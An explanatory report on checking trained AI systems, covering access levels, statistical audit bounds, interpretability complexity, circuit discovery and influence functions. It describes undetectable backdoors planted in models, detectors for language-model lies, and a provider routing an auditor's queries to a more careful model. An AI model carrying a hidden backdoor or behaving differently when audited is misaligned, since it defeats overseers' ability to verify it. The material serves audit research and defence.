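# Whether an AI system can be checked after training: access to its training data and internal workings

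## What it means to check an AI system after training

Developers build most of today's AI systems with machine learning. They run a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit a collection of examples, rather than writing the system's decision rules themselves. As a result, they often can't explain how the finished system works. Checking such a system after training means finding out what it learned, which examples it learned it from, and why it gives a particular output. Developers want to know this before release. Auditors, regulators and people affected by the system's decisions may want to know it years later, with much less information available.

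The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (April 2019) includes a trial checklist by a panel of 52 experts. In the section on explainability, the experts ask whether developers can "analyse" their "training and testing data", and whether they can change and update it over time. They also ask whether developers can examine a model's interpretability after training, or have access to the "internal workflow of the model".

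Neither question was in the draft that the panel, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, circulated in December 2018, and neither remained after the pilot phase. In the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment* (2020), the group asks instead whether a developer can trace which data the system used to make a decision, and which model or rules led to it. A lender could satisfy a narrow version of this with a log entry that records the application, the ten values used and the model version. The entry would be useful in a dispute, but it wouldn't explain why the model turned the applicant down. The group had acknowledged in its 2018 draft that traceability can show how a decision came about but not always why.

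The group's final list still includes questions, under other headings, about whether the training data is current, complete and representative, and whether the developer can trace where it came from. It no longer includes the question about looking inside a trained model. Asking "which rules" still reveals how a system of hand-written rules works, but for a system that learned from examples, it yields only the name of the model.

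### Two readings of "workflow"

The phrase "internal workflow" has two quite different meanings, and a developer could honestly answer yes on one and no on the other.

In the glossary of the 2020 list, the High-Level Expert Group on AI defines a model's workflow as the phases needed to build it: collecting and preparing data, developing and training the model, measuring its accuracy, tuning, use, maintenance and keeping track of versions. By this definition, the 2019 question is about the development process and can be answered from a good archive. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, uses "workflow" in much the same way in its course material on explaining AI decisions, to cover how a team designs and deploys a system.

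But the 2019 question describes the workflow as internal and mentions it alongside interpretability after training. That suggests the other reading, in which the question concerns the trained model's internal computation, or what happens between an input and an output. An archive can't show this, so someone has to examine the model itself and interpret what they find. The 2020 definition can't settle what the experts meant in 2019, because it came later, in a list whose transparency questions no longer use the word "workflow". Both readings describe something worth checking, but they require different materials and methods.

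### What there is to look at

Suppose a lender has records of 20,000 past loans, each listing ten facts about the borrower (income, missed payments and so on) and whether the borrower repaid. The formula is learned from 16,000 of these records, called the training data. The lender sets aside the other 4,000, called the test data, and uses them only to measure how well the formula does on loans that played no part in building it.

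The formula multiplies each fact by a number, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability of repayment:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the ten facts about one applicant. The w's are the eleven weights, and training means finding good values for them. The numbers the formula produces along the way (the ten products and the sum z) correspond to what engineers call activations in a larger model. Activations change with each applicant, while the weights stay the same.

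Training also uses the gradient, which measures how much, and in which direction, a result would change if one increased a number slightly. Say the formula gives a borrower with two missed payments a 0.6 probability of repaying, and the borrower did repay. For the standard measure of error, the gradient with respect to the missed-payments weight is (0.6 − 1) × 2 = −0.8. The minus sign means that raising the weight would reduce the error, so the training procedure raises it a little. Over thousands of such steps, the weights stop changing much. An examiner can also compute the gradient with respect to the input instead of the weights, to find which small change to an application would move the score most.

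A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has the same parts but far more of them. It cuts text into short pieces and computes a probability for every piece that might come next. It does this through dozens of layers, each of which computes thousands of weighted sums and passes them on. Llama 70B has about 70 billion weights, while the loan formula has eleven. It is one of four language models examined in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Operators rarely store a model's activations, so an investigator who wants the activations behind last month's answer has to run the same model on the same input again (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*).

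### Levels of access

Examiners' access varies widely, and the usual terms for it come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adopts these terms and adds "outside-the-box" for everything that surrounds the model.

| Access | What the examiner can use | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the examiner's choice, and the outputs | Running test sets; trying by hand to provoke failures |
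| White-box | Also the weights, activations and gradients | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures; study of the internal computation; further training to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | The development process: data, code, documentation, internal test results | Inspecting the data; tracing a fault to a decision by the developer; choosing better tests |

Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box access, such as an interface that returns the probability of each word along with the text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the black, grey and white levels as cumulative and outside-the-box access as separate. This fits the two readings of "workflow" well, because an examiner needs white-box materials to study the internal computation and outside-the-box materials to study the development process, and can easily have either without the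 other.

The labels are less settled than they look in the table. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count training data as part of white-box access. Sources also disagree on how to classify fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Casper and colleagues put it under white-box access, *Frontier AI Auditing* under outside-the-box, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) under grey-box. Readers therefore learn little from a report that an auditor "had white-box access" unless they know what that access included.

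The term "black box" has two meanings that are easily confused. In the 2020 list, the expert group uses "blackboxes" for cases where nobody can explain why a model produced an output, whereas "black-box access" describes what someone is permitted to see. An applicant who sees only the letter of refusal has black-box access to the loan formula, though any statistician could easily explain it. A large language model remains largely a black box in the expert group's sense, even to the company that owns all its weights.

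### Looking, understanding, and changing something

People often confuse three conditions when they ask whether someone can check a model. The examiner must be allowed to look at the relevant material, be able to understand it, and be able to change something and check again. The third condition matters because testing a guess about why a model behaves as it does requires altering the supposed cause and watching the result. The 2019 questions include all three conditions but somewhat mix them up. "Access" is about permission, "interpretability" is about understanding, and changing and updating the data comes close to the third, though the experts did not say that anyone should retrain the model afterwards.

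The lender's analyst can examine both the formula and its training, because she has the eleven weights, the 20,000 records and the code that split the records and fitted the weights. Explaining a score is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an applicant's sum z comes to 0.4, which gives a repayment probability of 0.60, and the lender requires 0.70. The weight on missed payments is −0.8 and the applicant has missed two, which contributes −1.6. Without them, z would be 2.0 and the probability 0.88, above the lender's threshold. This fully explains why the formula gave that score, but it explains less about why people repay. If income and years in employment rise together in the records, training can divide the weight between them in several ways that predict almost equally well, so the analyst cannot judge the importance of either from its weight alone. The arithmetic also does not show that missed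 payments cause default.

If the analyst learns that one branch entered incomes wrongly, she can also delete its records, refit the formula in seconds and rescore the refused applicant. The standard fitting method normally produces the same weights from the same data, so any difference in the new score comes from the deletion. If the lender had thrown the records away, she could still explain every score from the weights, but she could not find out how the missed-payments weight came to be −0.8, or what it would have been without the faulty branch.

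Suppose the same lender pays for access to a large language model over the internet and uses it to sort applications. Its analyst can only send text, read the text that comes back, perhaps with word probabilities, and read whatever documentation the provider publishes. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access prevents users from studying a system's components separately, including its input and output filters. If the service declines to assess an application, she therefore cannot tell whether the model or a filter is responsible. External evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or model internals either, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

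An auditor given the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would have 70 billion numbers without labels. The expert group's 2018 draft explained that training sets a neural network's parameters to values that are hard to relate to its results. Researchers have made progress on this problem, but more access still does not bring an equal gain in understanding. Auditors and companies dispute how much access an audit needs. When Goyal and colleagues trained small detectors to spot lies by language models, activations from a single layer provided most of the benefit. Adding more layers did not always help with kinds of lie that were missing from the detectors' training examples.

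Intervening is even harder. The analyst can experiment on the input by rewording an application and sending it again, but she cannot remove a document from the training data. Only the provider can retrain the model, and for the largest models a training run takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. If the provider sells fine-tuning, she can train a copy of the model on additional examples, but she cannot remove any it was already trained on. Even repeating a query may give a different answer, because such services usually pick words partly at random. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers also update models without notice, which breaks reproducibility. They advise investigators to keep transcripts, timestamps and the interface version, and they list proving which model version was running as an unsolved problem.

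Many cases fall between these two. Some companies publish part of what they build; *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) names Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek. Anyone who downloads published weights can inspect them, alter them and rerun a frozen copy for years. But if the developer kept the training data private, they cannot retrain the model with a suspect document left out. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which three parties have different kinds of access. A financial adviser's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The advisory firm has the logs, the standing instructions and the documents the assistant consulted, and can replay the parts it controls. The model's provider can test whether somebody corrupted the fine-tuning data. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs, so it has to build a substitute model and reason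 from that, and it will be the least certain of the three about the cause.

### What the evidence can establish

Checking an AI system means testing a claim about it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that is supposed to maintain a certain accuracy on noisy images. The auditor adds noise to the test images and measures the classifier's accuracy. Most of the claims relevant to this report are harder to test, such as the claim that a particular document caused a particular answer, or that a model has no hidden behaviors. Research on these claims has produced several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

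Mathematical proofs provide the most general evidence. A proof that no examiner with a given kind of access can detect a given defect applies to every method, including those not yet invented, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The remaining question is whether real models meet those assumptions.

If a method estimates that certain training examples caused an output, researchers can test the estimate by removing those examples, retraining the model and comparing the outputs. This is the closest researchers can get to a correct answer about the data's effect, but the cost limits most such tests to small models. One retrained model is seldom enough, because two training runs of a neural network on identical data usually end in different weights.

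In a third line of work, experimenters train a defect into a model and ask auditors to find it. Because they know what the defect is, they can score the auditors, which is almost never possible with a commercial system. The score applies only to the kinds of defects the experimenters thought to plant, and defects that arise by accident in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find.

Inspecting real training and test sets can show that a fault exists, such as wrong labels or test questions that also occur in the training data. Finding no fault is weaker evidence, since the inspectors may have looked for the wrong thing. Even a fault they do find may have had little effect on the model. Finally, the record of what companies have let outsiders see can show which of these methods outsiders could have applied to a deployed system, but not what they would have found.

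## What can be proved about checking a trained model

Suppose a company claims that its medical chatbot almost never gives dangerous advice, and an auditor has black-box access to the chatbot. She sends it 3,000 questions drawn at random from those people ask it, and finds no dangerous answers. This result can support a statistical guarantee, but a weaker one than it sounds.

Call the true failure rate p. If each question is an independent draw, the chance of seeing no failure in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

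(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 questions without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails at most about 0.1% of the time, because at any higher rate fewer than 5% of such audits would find no failures. If people use the chatbot 100 million times, there could still be up to 100,000 dangerous answers. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, she would need 300 million questions without a failure.

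The auditor also has to recognise failures. If she misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The bound also assumes that she is using the same model as everyone else. A company that recognises her account or writing style can route her questions to a more careful version of the model, and her 3,000 answers then put no limit on how often the system fails other people.

The bound applies to the average failure rate over all questions, so it is a poor guide when rare questions matter most. Suppose one question in a million is about a particular pair of drugs, and the chatbot always answers it with dangerous advice. The auditor has about a 0.3% chance of drawing even one such question, and her bound on the overall rate remains true despite these failures. She would probably find more failures by testing drug combinations on purpose. But her questions would no longer be a random sample of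 what people ask, so finding no failures wouldn't bound the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Explanations from a remote service

Some services also give reasons for their decisions, and an auditor might check those instead. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a service to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it was their shoes. A person he turns away can confirm that she is wearing those shoes, but not that he refuses everyone who wears them, as he would if the shoes were a real reason.

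To turn this into a proof, Le Merrer and Trédan divide the facts about a person into legitimate ones and ones the provider wants to hide, such as age or sex. They require each explanation to fit the person's own data and to lead to the decision she received. A dishonest lender can meet both requirements and still lie. It first decides with a model that uses age. It then picks a second model that ignores age but gives the same answer for this one applicant, and sends her an explanation of the second model.

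Such a stand-in always exists. Every yes-or-no model that uses only legitimate facts has an opposite, which gives a yes wherever the first gives a no, and vice versa. For any applicant, exactly one model in each pair matches the lender's decision, so half of all legitimate models could serve as the stand-in. An applicant with a single explanation therefore can't tell an honest lender from a dishonest one.

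An examiner can expose the lie by comparing several decisions. If two applicants have the same legitimate facts but get different decisions, the lender must have used something else. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a pair exists for every model that relies on the hidden facts. But in the worst case the examiner has to try every possible input to find one, and until she has, failing to find a pair doesn't clear the lender.

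To see how hard the search is, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and marks each as a good or bad risk. They set aside 50 customers and replaced four of each customer's entries (employment, sex-and-status, age and foreigner) with those of the other 49 in turn. Swapping all four entries changed the prediction in 4.25% of cases on average, while swapping only sex-and-status changed it in 0.27%. They calculate that an examiner would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to have less than a 1% chance of wrongly clearing the model. (The formula behind the rule of three gives about 106 and 1,700 for a 1% chance; the published figures fit a 0.1% chance better.) An examiner could manage either number unless the provider blocks users who send too many queries, which they expect to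 be an easy defence.

Le Merrer and Trédan's proof applies to people who see only decisions and explanations. An examiner with the lender's weights can run as many pairs as she likes, though this helps only if the lender really uses those weights. For people without the weights, they suggest cryptographic protocols that would let a provider prove its explanation genuine, or systems in which users pool what they observe. Neither would catch a model that ignores age but relies on something closely tied to it, such as how long someone has held a bank account, because such a model is legitimate under their definition.

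### How hard the questions are with full access

An examiner who has the weights can compute the model's output on any input, so she doesn't need to rely on the provider's account of what the model does. But she may still need an enormous amount of computation to find out why it produces that output.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer the same questions about three types of model. The first is a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. The second is a linear model, which is a weighted sum with a cut-off, like the loan formula. The third is a simple neural network, with layers of weighted sums in which negative results become zero. To keep the comparison clean, the paper considers only models that take a list of yes-or-no facts and return a yes or a no.

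Computer scientists measure difficulty by how the running time grows with the size of the problem. They usually call a method fast if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, so that doubling the size might multiply the time by four or eight. For harder problems, the only sure method may be to try every possibility. With 50 yes-or-no facts there are about 1.1 quadrillion possible applicants. A computer that tries a million a second needs 36 years to try them all, and each additional fact doubles that time.

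The harder problems fall into classes. NP contains those for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one is slow. For instance, it is easy to check that changing three particular facts flips a decision. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. With coNP-complete problems, a counterexample is easy to check but may be hard to find. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can mean solving a coNP problem. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which can be much harder than finding one.

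| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k facts flip it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts settle it, whatever the rest are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k facts that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible applicants with these facts would the model accept? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

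The first question is easy for a linear model such as the loan formula. To flip a refusal with the fewest changes, the analyst ranks the facts by how much changing each one would raise the sum, then changes them in that order until the sum passes the threshold. This doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of changing one fact can depend on the others. Changing either of two facts alone might do nothing, while changing both flips the decision.

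These results support the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than decision trees and linear models, but they don't give a simple ranking of trees and linear models. Finding a small set of facts that settles a decision is NP-complete for decision trees, which many people regard as among the most transparent models. Counting is hard for linear models, but Barceló and colleagues prove that a fast method can approximate the count as closely as one likes, and that under standard assumptions no such method exists for neural networks. How interpretable a model is therefore depends partly on what one wants to know about it.

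Barceló and colleagues also compare shallow and deep networks, under a further unproved assumption and with a limit on how many digits each weight can have. They show that the question of flipping a decision is strictly harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. They acknowledge that these results don't measure whether a person would understand the answer. The results also concern questions with exact answers. Many popular methods instead assign each fact a share of the credit for a decision, and separate impossibility theorems limit those methods.

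### The cost of finding circuits

Researchers who study a network's internal computation often look for a circuit, a group of neurons (units that each compute one weighted sum) that accounts for some behaviour. They hope to find one small enough to understand. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how much computation this search takes.

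In one basic version of the circuit search problem, the examiner has a network and a single input, and wants a circuit of limited size that gives the same output when all the other neurons are off. Checking a candidate circuit takes one run. But a network with 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of the search are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The search remains hard when the network is shallow, and in many cases it remains hard even if the examiner accepts a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest, or a method that only succeeds with high probability.

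An examiner usually wants a circuit that matches the network on every possible input, not just the ones she tried. Adolfi and colleagues prove that searching for such a global circuit differs in difficulty from searching for a local one, which only has to match on particular inputs. They use this to explain why experimenters had found circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour on the test inputs but failed on others.

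Some less demanding searches are fast. The examiner can look for a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, rather than for the smallest circuit. For a single input, she can turn off neurons one after another until the output changes. The neurons that were on just before the change form the circuit, and the last one she turned off is the neuron whose removal breaks it. This takes at most one run per neuron. The circuit may include many neurons that contribute nothing, so it isn't a very good explanation, but she learns where she could intervene.

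### One network, two explanations

Even a small circuit that matches the network on every input may not be the only one. Consider a network that flags a joint loan application when exactly one of the two applicants has signed. Let a be 1 if the first applicant has signed and 0 if not, and let b be the same for the second. The network has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₃ = max(0, a − b)

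h₄ = max(0, b − a)

It flags the application if h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is greater than 0.5.

With h₃ and h₄ off, the network counts the signatures and cancels the count if there are two. With h₁ and h₂ off, it checks whether the two entries differ. Each pair of neurons gives the right answer in all four possible cases, but no single neuron does. One analyst could report that the network counts signatures and another that it compares the entries, and both would get a perfect score on any test of whether their circuit reproduces the network's decisions.

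With four neurons, anyone can see that both mechanisms run side by side. In a network with millions, an analyst who has found one of them may have no sign that the other exists, and if she disables the one she found, the behaviour will remain. She could also guess the algorithm and look for the place where the network carries it out, but either guess would succeed, so finding one algorithm wouldn't rule out the other. It would help more to look for neurons that belong to every minimal circuit for the behaviour, which Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit. The four-neuron network has no such neurons, which would at least warn an analyst that she had found only one of several explanations.

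Training a network with or without a particular record can produce the same weights, so nobody can verify from the weights alone that a developer has deleted the record.

### Removing a defect without detecting it

The results on circuits and explanations hold even if nobody tried to make the network hard to read, but a dishonest supplier might try. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is 90% accurate, but the supplier has given it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that lets the supplier control the result for certain inputs. The supplier could, for example, keep a secret list of people whose returns always pass. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that in some cases no examiner can detect such a backdoor, even with access to the weights, unless she can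 break standard cryptography.

In the 2024 paper, a reply to that result, Goldwasser and colleagues argue that an examiner may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, much as handwashing removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The technique comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that 60 + 70 should give 30, but it is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 23 and 58, the user picks a random number, say 71. She runs the program on 23 + 71, which gives 94, and on 58 − 71, which gives 87. Then she runs it on 94 + 87 and gets 81, the right answer. The program gets all three steps right about 61% of the time (0.85³), even if 23 + 58 is one of the sums it always gets wrong. If she repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer,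 that answer is very unlikely to be wrong, though she never learns which sums the program gets wrong.

Something similar works for a model if the true answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose the correct credit score is very nearly a weighted sum of facts about the applicant, and a lender doesn't trust a supplier's model on one particular applicant. The lender generates two artificial applicants. Each looks like a random draw on its own, but the two lie on a straight line with the real applicant. Suppose the model scores them 70 and 80, and they are at distances of 4 and 6 from the real applicant, in the same direction. The score rises by 5 per unit of distance, so the real applicant, at distance 0, should get 50. The lender repeats this on other lines through the real applicant and takes the median, so that a few corrupted answers make no difference. Because the lender never runs the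 model on the real applicant, any false score the supplier planted for that applicant doesn't affect the result.

The lender needs neither the weights nor any data of its own for this method, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of facts. But the method loses accuracy, because extending a line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, with n facts, the error is guaranteed to be at most 20n times that of the original model. To guarantee corrected scores within one point with ten facts, the original model would have to be accurate to within 0.005 points for almost all applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version that loses less accuracy, if the noise in the true scores is harmless and the lender has some correctly labelled examples.

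An examiner can also repair a whole model at once when the inputs are yes-or-no facts and the true answers depend on a limited number of strong patterns among them, as they do when a shallow decision tree determines the answers. She uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then estimates the strength of each from fresh data. Any sufficiently accurate model would lead her to the same patterns, so the supplier's choice among such models doesn't affect the repair. For some functions of this type, the repair takes much less computation than the best known method of training a new model.

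The examiner doesn't have to trust the supplier for any of this. She can check the model's overall accuracy on a random sample, and the repaired model is guaranteed to be essentially the same whichever accurate model she started from. But she has to assume that the true answers follow a rule of the right form and that inputs are spread evenly over a known range. Goldwasser and colleagues say that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. These particular assumptions might be reasonable for a credit score, but it is hard to see how they would apply to a chatbot's answers. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

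The repair also has drawbacks. If an unusual applicant deserves a score that departs from the general rule, the corrected score will be wrong. Because the examiner never detects anything, she also can't tell the tax authority whether its supplier cheated.

Whether a defence is possible also depends on what the attacker controls. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose which input to corrupt, but not the true answers. They contrast this with work from the same year by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, in which the attacker chooses the true rule, the input is random, and the defender can see inside the model. In that setting, defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

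### Worst cases and ordinary networks

A proof that a problem is NP-complete is about how computing time grows on the hardest cases. It doesn't show that any particular network is hard to examine. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only about a million possible input combinations, and a laptop can try them all. Programs often solve larger practical examples of NP-complete problems quickly too. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases among the limitations of their work, and would like to know which properties make a model hard to explain in practice.

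Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about these problems to assume that the real ones are easier. They also point to experiments in which methods for finding circuits gave conflicting results or found circuits that didn't reproduce the network's behaviour. These failures are only weak evidence that real networks come close to the worst case, because the methods may have been poor.

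The gap was large in the German Credit experiment, where checking a few hundred or a few thousand pairs would be enough, without an exhaustive search. But nobody had trained those networks to hide anything. If a lender used age against only a handful of applicants, far fewer pairs would reveal the bias. Worst-case proofs probably matter most when somebody gains by constructing the worst case, and matter less to a company that wants to understand its own model.

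Researchers have also kept looking for explanations that come with proofs, in work such as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The hardness results don't rule this out, because a method can produce a proof for one network without being fast on every network.

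## Tracing an output back to the training data

The proofs so far mostly concern what a trained model computes. To learn which training examples made it behave that way, researchers can run an experiment. The lender's analyst, who could refit the formula without a faulty branch's records, can also refit it without a single borrower's record and see how an applicant's score changes. That change is the record's effect, and statisticians call the method leave-one-out retraining.

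Let θ be the weights that training produces from all n examples, and θ₋z the weights it produces without example z. The loss L(z_test, θ) measures the model's error on the output in question.

effect of z = L(z_test, θ₋z) − L(z_test, θ)

A positive effect means the model does worse without z. For a chatbot's answer, the examiner can use a loss that grows as the answer becomes less probable. A positive effect then means the model would have been less likely to give this answer if it had not been trained on z.

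At one second per refit, the analyst could test all 16,000 training records in about four and a half hours. A developer whose language model takes a month to train would need a month for each document, or more than 83,000 years to test a million documents one after another. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a document's effect without retraining the model, and they call this training data attribution.

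### The influence function

The best-known estimate comes from statistics in the 1970s and 1980s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. The method estimates how the model's predictions would change if a training example counted for slightly more or less, rather than removing the example.

Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss R(θ) over the n examples. Now give example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The best weights move by some amount Δ. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

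∇R(θ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0

Before the change, ∇R(θ) was already zero. For a small move, ∇R(θ + Δ) is therefore close to HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Leaving out products of two small numbers gives

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting move by the gradient of the test loss gives the estimated effect on the output:

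effect of z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

The last term is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and it is small when the model fits that example well. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much moving the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the data. In directions where that loss would barely rise, a small gradient can move the weights a long way. The first gradient measures how much the output depends on each weight.

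The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is a simple test case. The model has one weight, θ, and the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². Training gives θ = 5. The gradient for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 9 will move the mean by ⅓ × (−4) = −1.33. The mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so the actual move is −2. The estimate is too small because it still divides by three although only two numbers are left. With n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is 67% for three numbers and 99% for a hundred. For models like this, the gap nearly disappears with more data because removing one example from many hardly changes the total curvature.

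Another error arises because the formula approximates the loss, which is a curve, with a straight line. If the test value is 6, the formula predicts that removing 9 will raise the loss by 1.33, but the loss actually rises by 4.

The Hessian becomes too large to write out for larger models. It has 121 entries for a model with eleven weights, but would have about 5 × 10²¹ for one with 70 billion. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient once for each output, then combining the result with each training example's gradient.

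### Early tests against retraining

Koh and Liang first tried the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, of the same general type as the loan formula, with 55,000 training images. They took the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one wrongly classified digit and retrained the classifier without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also tested a small neural network with 2,616 weights, where the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. This test was less demanding because they continued training from the existing weights rather than starting again.

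Koh and Liang also showed how an analyst might use the method. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from the hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. A model trained on this data wrongly classified many other children. Its weights were little help in finding the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang computed how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

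In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones such as ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, the details of training and the choice of test image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five causes. Two are errors in the calculation, namely the straight-line approximation and the shortcut for the inverse Hessian, and both turned out to be small. The other three arise because the formula describes something other than retraining:

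- Retraining starts from fresh weights and may end at a very different solution, while the formula describes a small move from the existing weights.
- Engineers add a constant to the Hessian so that it has an inverse, and this also keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training would move the weights even if no example were missing.

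Bae and colleagues therefore propose a different target. They start from the trained network and raise its loss on the chosen example while keeping its weights, and its predictions on the training data, close to their original values. They compare influence estimates with this target and with two kinds of retraining, using networks that classify digits. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

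| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from existing weights | Bae and colleagues' target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They deleted only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are rough, but the first column is close to zero throughout. Bae and colleagues argue that their target is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is much less useful to an author who claims that a model would never have produced a passage without her book in the training data, because her claim is about training from scratch.

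### Predicting the effect of groups

Removing one image out of 50,000 changes a network so little that random differences between training runs can hide the effect. Ilyas, Park and colleagues avoided this problem in *Datamodels* (2022) by removing many images at once. They trained many classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts a classifier's output by adding up one number for each image in its training half. They tested the formula on new halves, and its predictions almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 classifiers trained on each half. However, fitting the formula takes so many training runs that the method only suits small models.

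In *TRAK* (2023), Park, Georgiev and colleagues proposed a substitute that needs less computation. They treat a trained network as if its output were a linear function of its weights, and compress each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. They demonstrated the method on image classifiers, the language models BERT and mT5, and CLIP, which matches images with text.

The usual test for such methods is now the linear datamodeling score, which grew out of this work. Researchers choose a few hundred random subsets of the training data, each leaving out, say, 1% of the examples. They retrain the model on each subset and record its loss on a test output. They also predict each loss by adding up the estimated effects of the missing examples. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, usually averaged over many test outputs. A method that gets the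 order right can therefore score well even if its predictions are far too large or too small.

Adding up separate effects also goes wrong when examples can substitute for one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) includes a case with four groups of examples, in which a behaviour appears only if training includes group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4. The behaviour could be an answer that needs two facts, each of which appears in two of the groups. Removing any single group changes nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives all four an effect of zero, although the answer depends on them completely. Giving each group a quarter of the credit also fails, because it predicts the same effect from removing groups 1 and 2, which eliminates the answer, as from removing groups 1 and 3, which leaves it intact.

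### Influence in large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from much smaller tables. For larger models, the most influential texts were related to the output more abstractly, and influence carried over between languages. But influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases came in the opposite order. For instance, a text that names a company and then its founder might have almost no measured influence on a prompt that names the founder first.

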